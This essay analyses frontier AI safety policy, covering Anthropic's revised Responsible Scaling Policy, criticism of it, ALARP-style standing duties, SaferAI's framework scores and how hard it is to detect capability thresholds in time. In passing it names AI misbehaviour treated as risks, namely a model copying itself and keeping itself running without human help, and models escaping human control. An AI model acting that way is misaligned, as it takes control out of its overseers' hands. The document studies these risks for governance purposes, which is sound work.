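Under the old RSP, one list of thresholds and safeguards served as advice to the world, a framework for assessing risk in public, and Anthropic's own plan. Karnofsky separated these three roles. The thresholds remain, but the safeguards that would keep the risk low are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan is in the Roadmap, and its assessments of risk are in the Risk Reports.

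The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model show that neither the best-resourced states nor the company's own staff, including its chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run experimental security projects, keep thorough records of its AI development, systematically test how its models behave, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports.

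*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors lagged behind. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The existing ASL-3 protections stay in place either way, so the change weakens Anthropic's promises for future models but not its current safeguards.

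The Roadmap contains the dated goals, which RSP 3.0 describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company may change them, but it says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to reach it. When Karnofsky and his colleagues drew up the first Roadmap, they asked who would have to take part in each goal and whether those people thought it was doable. They also asked in what circumstances they might regret setting it.

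As of October 2026, Anthropic aims to finish most of its planned broad security improvements by July 1, 2027. By January 1, 2027, it wants central records of all its critical AI development, with AI systems searching them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also wants a system that can investigate cyberattacks with little or no human help. Much of this is work that no capability threshold triggers, which Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out.

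Risk Reports replace documents in which Anthropic argued that it had met a required standard. A Risk Report only has to state how high the risk is. It covers the models Anthropic has released and some it uses only internally, describes the evidence and safeguards, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the risk. It must also record any Roadmap goals Anthropic missed. Karnofsky thinks people will write more honestly when a bad finding no longer forces the company to stop.

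If Anthropic finds that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, its report must also compare the company with those rivals and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report.

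Anthropic had made four more, smaller revisions by July. Since version 3.2, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version. It also narrows who sees the completely unredacted text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows.

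### Promises that depend on competitors

Under RSP 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

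Anthropic makes a weaker promise about ordinary improvements in safeguards. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. People worry most about this case, and Anthropic thinks pausing alone in it would do harm. In other cases, the company may not know enough about its rivals to tell whether the conditions hold. Karnofsky expects this part of the policy to do little good or harm as written, and sees it mostly as a signal of what Anthropic intends.

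Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic had ruled out pausing in all other cases. Version 3.1 made clear that it had not, and the policy now says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no listed case applies. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it leaves the decision with the company.

### Dated goals are still deadlines

Karnofsky's position can resemble a call for steady diligence, because both would give more attention to ordinary security. But a Roadmap goal has a completion date, and he values it because a public date makes people hurry and coordinate. Staff racing to finish the listed goals may neglect whatever isn't on the list, just as they may have neglected basic security while working on ASL-3. And work such as patching servers has to continue after July 1, 2027, whether or not Anthropic has met its goal by then.

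A date has practical advantages over a threshold. Staff know it in advance, they can start work without waiting for a test result, and the company can move it if something more useful comes up. Anthropic does not think every task needs a dated goal. In May 2026 it decided against setting a new one for how long it keeps customers' data, because it thought other internal processes would get the work done.

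The disadvantage of dated goals is that a model may become dangerous before the date arrives. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the deadline for its broad security improvements. A capability-triggered commitment would require the company to finish the required safeguards first or hold the model back, whereas the Roadmap allows it to go ahead and report that the work is unfinished.

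### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The most heated criticism of version 3.0 was about trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that people had relied on that commitment and that Anthropic had broken it.

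He collected evidence of how strongly the company's staff had presented it. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Anthropic's employees about their promises for years, said they had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, and that he never said Anthropic would not move them.

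Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and every version had some kind of escape clause. Williams and Freund trace how the clause broadened. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even that clause applied only if another developer was going to cross the threshold first, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to be the first.

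Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He denies ever seeing a voluntary pause as the goal, and points out that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses and treated regulation as the route to success. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself has been consistent. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, told critics that many staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

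More seriously, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of using the apparent firmness of the RSP to dismiss its critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas accepted that the RSP had helped with recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the company had hoped to make such commitments easier to write into law.

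This shows that Anthropic benefited from a belief that its own staff encouraged and that it did not correct, but not that it made the promise intending to break it. Almost nobody on either side thinks Anthropic should now pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held to account for having published it. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision.

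Critics ask what any promise in Anthropic's policy is worth if the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. Mowshowitz wants the company to replace the word "committed" with "intending". Karnofsky replies that revising the policy is hard, since this revision took a year of effort. He wants people to judge a change on its merits and not assume that any loosening is dishonourable. But public anger was the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. Mowshowitz complains that Karnofsky treats this anger as a reason to make fewer promises, which would leave nothing to enforce the ones that remain.

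### Whether the new design gets more safety work done

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's current policy is better than its earlier one, which is a separate question from whether the company behaved badly in 2023. He grants that public goals make a company more likely to do the work, but expects them to do little to constrain its leaders once they would rather do something else. In a follow-up post, he adds that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for releasing a model but decides for itself whether the argument is good.

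Karnofsky answers that the old RSP had worked mainly by making a goal common knowledge within the company, and that a Roadmap goal can do the same. Missing a Roadmap goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He admits that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of having to stop training new models, and calls the overall effect an open question.

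The success of Anthropic's ASL-3 filters doesn't show how well a clear public goal would have worked alone. The people who built the filters had such a goal, but Anthropic had also promised not to release certain models without them. Karnofsky credits the goal, while his critics would credit the threat of being unable to release the models.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three realistic options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They preferred the third. The second would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They especially valued the reports on models that Anthropic uses only internally, which can be dangerous before any customer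 sees them.

They also identified several weaknesses. Anthropic chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. About once a year an outside party checks whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether the results were any good. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Either promise would have been a fairly small burden, and the company could have kept it whatever its competitors did.

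They also worry that a Risk Report will not alarm people the way a pause would, even if Anthropic says in it that the risk is unacceptable and deploys the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment causes alarm. The reports are a partial defence, because Anthropic must say in them whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, but no action is required if one has.

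Other companies might copy the looser promises and leave out the reports. Karnofsky concedes that the text of the RSP doesn't force a company to write a good Risk Report or set demanding goals. He hopes outsiders will compare what different companies publish and shame the ones that do it badly. For this to work, they have to read the documents closely, and each company needs some staff who care about the subject.

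Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Later in 2026, the company postponed a training run for six weeks, which was probably shorter than he had in mind. The postponement suggests that a company can delay training without a general promise to do so, but we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do if the safeguards took years to develop.

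## The case for standing duties that apply at every capability level

A company can be below every capability threshold and on schedule with every dated goal while leaving an easy fix undone. This looks odd to people trained in conventional risk management, because the operator of an airline or a nuclear plant has to look for risks, reduce them and monitor them for as long as it operates. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation SaferAI, works out what the same duty would mean for an AI developer. Its aim is to keep risk below an agreed level "at all times".

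### Why capability is a poor stand-in for risk

The scheme starts with a risk tolerance, the maximum risk allowed, stated as a probability and a severity. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer would work out which test results indicate too much danger, and how well its safeguards must then perform to keep the risk within the tolerance. In a fictional example, a company whose model scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises needs a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

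This is an if-then rule, so Campos and colleagues accept thresholds but object to those that aren't tied to an amount of risk. In their scheme, any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A company that names only a capability and a safeguard has therefore accepted some level of risk without disclosing it.

The likelihood of harm also depends on much besides a model's capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, such as who is trying to cause it. Suppose a company releases a model in January. By June its score on a hacking test hasn't changed, but criminals have built tools around it and ten times as many people use it. The risk has risen, though the model has crossed no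 threshold. Campos and colleagues would have the company also track outside signals, such as growing criminal use of language models.

Companies' frameworks also tend to judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to judge the total, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A model just below five thresholds could be more dangerous overall than one that has crossed a single threshold.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic complaint about five frameworks from early 2025 and before. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but write for themselves. They argue that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since later users may get more out of it than the testers did. Companies often write as if the test had settled the matter. The researchers show this by inserting the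 missing words into the companies' own sentences. In their version, for example, Google DeepMind's safeguards apply to models "assessed as" reaching a critical level.

They add that abilities tend to rise together, so a model that has crossed a threshold on the company's list may well have crossed another that nobody thought to list. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. A threshold for a danger like that is hard to write. General precautions can still help, because a company that watches its systems closely may catch a model doing something that was not in any threat model.

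But Collman and colleagues want more than steady diligence. They want each company to estimate the total risk it imposes, including from dangers it hasn't identified, and to stop development if the risk exceeds the benefits, which they expect an honest estimate to show. Their critique is good evidence that thresholds miss some risks, but it supports halting development at least as much as it supports standing duties.

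### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI later used its scheme to grade the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) turned the scheme into 65 weighted criteria, grouped into identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. They applied the criteria to the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

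The table adds METR's finding on which frameworks contain capability thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score | Capability thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Yes |
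| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | No |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for new science. Some of the lowest scores were for continuous work. Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk they didn't already know about, and the other three scored at most 10%. Ten scored 10% or less on watching for changes in risk outside the company. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

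These scores measure how far the companies are from SaferAI's own ideal. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents say. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them.

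Capability thresholds don't seem to push standing duties out of companies' policies. If they did, we might expect the three frameworks without thresholds to contain more of these duties, but NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere scored 23%, 18% and 7% on governance, against a median of 20%. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills and had the best mark for building attention to risk into daily work, but its overall score was still below the median. Companies that write thresholds seem to include more of everything else in their policies too. These scores don't show whether thresholds draw staff away from other work, because a policy can promise an audit that nobody has time to carry out.

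### As low as reasonably practicable

The best-known standing duty of this kind comes from British law. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to their employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable", as Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risk specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

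The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can leave out a measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a company can skip a safety measure that costs more than the harm it would prevent. The British rule is stricter. HSE says a company must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the company may have to spend two pounds to prevent one pound of harm. The company also has to prove that a measure wasn't reasonably practicable. The House of Lords confirmed this burden of proof in 1990 in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, and held that the likelihood of the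 danger is one of the factors to be weighed.

Nobody has to rewrite this rule as technology changes, because a safeguard that was once too expensive becomes compulsory when its cost falls enough or the risk grows enough.

### A worked comparison

Every number in this example is invented. A company uses AI agents on its own systems, and each year there is a 1% chance that an agent will do $500 million of damage. The expected harm is therefore $5 million a year. The next model, due in two years, will raise the chance to 10% and the expected harm to $50 million a year.

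The company could take three measures. Reading the agents' logs would remove 40% of the risk. Sealing off the test machines and rebuilding the data centre with separate networks would each remove another 20%. One possible policy requires all three once a model passes a hacking test, which today's model fails and the next one will pass. The alternative is an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, which requires each measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, defined here as more than three times the benefit.

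| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm avoided per year, today's model | Harm avoided per year, next model | Threshold policy requires it | ALARP rule requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the logs | $1 million | $2 million | $20 million | With the next model | Now |
| Sealing off test machines | $2 million | $1 million | $10 million | With the next model | Now |
| Rebuilding the data centre | $20 million | $1 million | $10 million | With the next model | With the next model |

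Under the threshold policy, the company reads no logs for two years and still complies fully. It leaves in place $4 million of expected harm that it could have prevented for $2 million. A security manager who asks for the money can't point to any promise the company would break by refusing, whereas under the ALARP rule, whoever refuses has to explain why.

The gap is smaller if the company expects to reach the threshold soon. Anthropic was developing its filters against weapons misuse months before it activated ASL-3, so a threshold can encourage early work on a safeguard that people expect to need soon. A threshold that still seems far away gives a company much less reason to take even easy, useful steps.

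The rebuilding shows a weakness of ALARP. If the company considers only the risk from today's model, it has no duty to rebuild until the next model arrives, and by then it is too late to start. To avoid this, the company would have to count the risk over the whole life of the data centre. HSE asks for roughly this in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which calls for a "life-cycle approach" at the design stage. But HSE also accepts that a measure expected of every new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an old one, so a company that builds cheaply first may face a weaker legal duty later.

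Each rule also gives the company a reason to understate a different number. The company gains from a low score on the hacking test under a threshold, and from a low estimate of the risk under ALARP. If it puts the chance of an incident at 0.1% instead of 1%, reading the logs costs $1 million to save an expected $200,000 a year, so it is no longer required. An outsider can repeat a hacking test, but nobody can easily disprove an estimate of how often something will happen when it has hardly ever happened before.

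### Duties on the developer and defences outside it

In the example, the logs and test machines belong to the company, whichever model it is running. A law that applies to one model at a time may never cover them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law could require a company to secure its research servers or prepare for incidents all year, including between releases.

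Regulating large developers still requires a threshold, since lawmakers have to define "large". A company's size, in revenue or spending, is much easier to observe than whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. But size is an even weaker indicator of danger than capability. The law would cover large companies with harmless models and could miss a small company that built a dangerous one cheaply.

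Even a careful developer controls only its own models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks good uses. It proposed helping society avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage, so that a given capability does less harm once it has spread.

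In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning models and restricting access to them won't be enough. They call societal resilience the most neglected of the defences they favour. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) supports them on one point. It warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

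Societal resilience may be becoming less neglected, at least in funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to it. Turning that money into better-defended hospitals and power grids will take time, which is a reason to start before any particular model looks alarming. Most of this work falls to governments and the organisations that run those services, so it can't replace an AI company's own duties.

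### Who decides what is reasonable

The obvious objection to ALARP is that "reasonably practicable" could mean almost anything. HSE concedes that there is "little guidance from the courts" on its meaning. In *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, the trade magazine SHP complains that the 1974 Act doesn't define the term and that no clear case law does either.

British inspectors judge whether a company has done enough partly by looking at what careful companies already do. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives them guidance on using good practice in this way. If others in the industry routinely take a precaution, a company will struggle to argue that it was impracticable. HSE also refuses to accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

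AI has less established practice to draw on, but it has some. An inspector could start from the provisions behind the 54% score and ask why a company that scored 18% hasn't adopted them. This would work best for governance and ordinary security, where older industries have long experience. It would be least useful for safeguards against models escaping human control, where the median company scored 6% and nobody yet knows what good practice would be.

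A more serious difficulty is that ALARP relies on an inspector and a court. Laws and accords now impose some standing duties on AI companies, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Without such a law, the company that would pay for a safeguard also decides whether it is worth the money. Threshold commitments have the same problem, but they give outsiders more to check, so a voluntary promise to do whatever is reasonable is probably worth less than one with a threshold. The standing duty looks much better when an inspector can demand the company's reasoning.

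Critics can also say that a duty with no date is easy to postpone. Patching servers, for example, is always important but rarely urgent. Campos and colleagues answer this with a risk register, a list that gives each risk a named owner and a plan with timelines and resources. They would also have companies do most of their risk management before the final training run, partly because a team facing a release date is under pressure to cut corners. Both measures are sensible, but they work by setting deadlines for individual pieces of a duty that never ends.

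Under ALARP, a company weighs each measure against the risk it removes, so it doesn't have to waste effort applying the same safeguards to harmless models as to dangerous ones. In the worked example, ALARP did not require the $20 million rebuilding while the rebuilding prevented only $1 million of harm a year. The company still has to do the weighing for every model, and a cautious legal department may add unnecessary paperwork to prove that it did. A simple threshold avoids most of this work for harmless models.

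### A constant minimum with triggers above it

Even with better enforcement, ALARP by itself would let a company keep running an enormous risk, as long as the company had taken every reasonable measure. This can happen when no affordable measure reduces the risk much.

Britain's nuclear industry deals with this by adding a fixed limit. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has a standing duty under ALARP to keep reducing the risk wherever that is reasonably practicable, and above the upper limit it must stop.

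AI developers can't yet estimate their risks well enough to use limits like these, so a capability threshold may have to determine when they stop. Campos and colleagues would have a developer monitor risks and safeguards continuously, whatever its models can do, and pause development if a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards aren't strong enough. The threshold would need a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave them out.

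Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar structure. Protections called ASL-2 applied to all its models, and models that reached certain thresholds also needed ASL-3. Stelling and colleagues found that the policy described the security half of ASL-2 in detail, from suppliers to offices to staff, but described ASL-3 security mostly by the result it should achieve. A company can more easily be specific about protections it already has, so a constant minimum is easy to write and check. But a minimum written this way records what the company was doing when it wrote the policy. Someone has to keep raising it as models improve and safeguards get cheaper, which an ALARP duty would require but a fixed list would not.

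For the hypothetical company, reading logs and using sealed test machines would be part of the minimum required at every capability level. Rebuilding the data centre would be tied to a capability threshold, set early enough to leave time for the work.

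## Can a company tell in time that a threshold has been crossed?

A capability threshold is useful as a trigger only if the company foresees the dangerous ability early enough to build the safeguard first. How much warning the company needs depends on how fast models improve. A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives figures for a rough calculation.

### How far below the line the work must start

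Developers often describe progress in terms of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how efficiently training uses it. In its footnote, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing power and efficiency each grow threefold, which multiplies to a ninefold "effective scaleup".

Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build. If models grow by a factor of 9 each year, they grow by a factor of 9^0.75, or about 5, in that time, so engineers have to start work when the company's best model is still a factor of about 5 below the threshold. If progress becomes twice as fast, the company makes two years' progress in one, and the yearly growth factor becomes 9 × 9, or 81. Engineers then have to start when the best model is a factor of 81^0.75, or 27, below the threshold.

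The company also has to find out that a model has passed the point where work should start. If it runs its evaluations every three months, that can take up to three months. Added to the nine months of building, this makes a full year, so the margins rise to 9 and 81.

| Time between evaluations | Margin needed at the normal pace | Margin needed at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant testing) | 5 times | 27 times |
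| Three months | 9 times | 81 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 243 times |

These numbers rest on generous assumptions. Anthropic gives the ninefold figure as an example, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that the company's tests are accurate, that staff start work on the day the results arrive, and that the company knows how much effective compute it takes to produce the dangerous ability, which nobody knows in advance.

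AI models can improve in jumps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor, Mythos Preview, in 2026 as several release cycles' worth of progress at once. A company that expected smooth growth could have gone from comfortably below a threshold to above it with a single model.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that work on safeguards will still take nine months. If AI tools make research twice as fast, they may also speed up this work. If they cut the nine months to four and a half, the margin at the faster pace falls back to about 5. A cut that large is plausible for software, such as a filter, but less so for a new data centre or a trial with human volunteers.

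### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's original policy set a fixed sixfold safety margin. At the pace in Anthropic's example, that margin would last almost ten months, or just under five at twice the pace. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. From then on, it had to make the case that its models were far enough from each threshold, with informal estimates of how much they would improve with further training.

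The same revision lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, or until effective compute had grown fourfold. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval kept its teams running tests when they could have been improving them. This is a good reason, since a test that misses an ability gives no warning, however often it is run. But the longer interval also reduced lead time, as the table shows.

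Anthropic also downgraded one of its first thresholds. In 2023 it had promised stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help (autonomous replication). In October 2024 it made this ability only a "checkpoint", which would lead to more tests and faster preparation. It said it had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not call for ASL-3.

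In March 2025, the company dropped a promise to define the evaluations for each new level of protection by the time it had models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2026, it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons around whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about watching for only that one.

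Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change, and some of the old thresholds were probably in the wrong place. Still, staff who plan backward from a threshold need it to stay the same. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants them to make real sacrifices before loosening one in response to a model that is about to cross it.

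### Doubt about safety and evidence of danger

Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that a model would help novices make weapons, which is a much easier condition to meet than showing that it would. In Karnofsky's view, even a later randomised trial did not provide compelling evidence of danger.

OpenAI has also given models its High rating as a precaution since 2025. Acting on doubt gives a company some of the lead time it needs, because doubt usually comes before proof. But some of the safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary. Many companies would accept that risk for a filter that refuses one request in 2,000, but few would for a long pause in training, so precaution works best where the safeguard disrupts little.

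Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold can last much longer for some risks than for others. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In that field, testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated network and see whether it succeeds. Doubts about biology are likely to last longer, because testers can't let novices make a real weapon.

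Tests of a model's ability to do AI research have a different problem: the tasks become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed before, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the model's results seemed in line with earlier trends.

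So without an upper limit, the company has to rely on trends and judgement, though the missing limit is not evidence that the model is dangerous. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If this finding holds, companies will have to rely on trends and judgement more often.

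Reassuring evidence can also arrive late. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if that had been the only evidence.

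METR accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Evidence that arrives after a release cannot help a company decide whether to release the model. METR asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, which would show a change as it begins. METR also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of the research itself.

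### What counts as doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic either observes or expects, that is probably related to the automation of AI research.

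This second route has several conditions:

- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

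If Anthropic's baseline includes months in which AI was already helping its researchers, the baseline will be higher and the doubling harder to reach.

Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice within five months of the February 2026 overhaul of its policy. It called the April revision mostly a clarification, with some substantive changes. The July revision dealt with the case where AI makes research much faster while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have halved the pace of progress, but AI keeps the pace unchanged. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the speed-up. It conceded that the threshold, which it meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

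The threshold measures how fast models improve, not how much faster researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how much the two can differ. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unpublished evidence.

Anthropic's own example illustrates her argument. In a normal year, computing power and efficiency each contribute a factor of 3, for a total of 9. If the pace doubles, one year brings two years' progress, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency has to improve by a factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3). That is three years' worth of efficiency gains in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times the normal rate.

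Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't provide more of it. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and output depends on the square root of each. To triple output through labour alone, labour has to become nine times as productive. Doubling progress would therefore take a speed-up of roughly four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

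Her result is very uncertain, as she says, and depends on the simple model. But if it is even roughly right, the way the threshold is defined means it will be crossed late. AI could make researchers several times as productive, and greatly change who does the work and who checks it, before overall progress had doubled.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a determination

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) used the revised threshold. It covered the company's models as of July 15, a week after the revision took effect. Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached the threshold because leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

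The report covered Model 2, which Anthropic was using only internally. Anthropic's measures differed on how large an advance it was over Mythos 5. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, or about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

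Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall "seems plausible".

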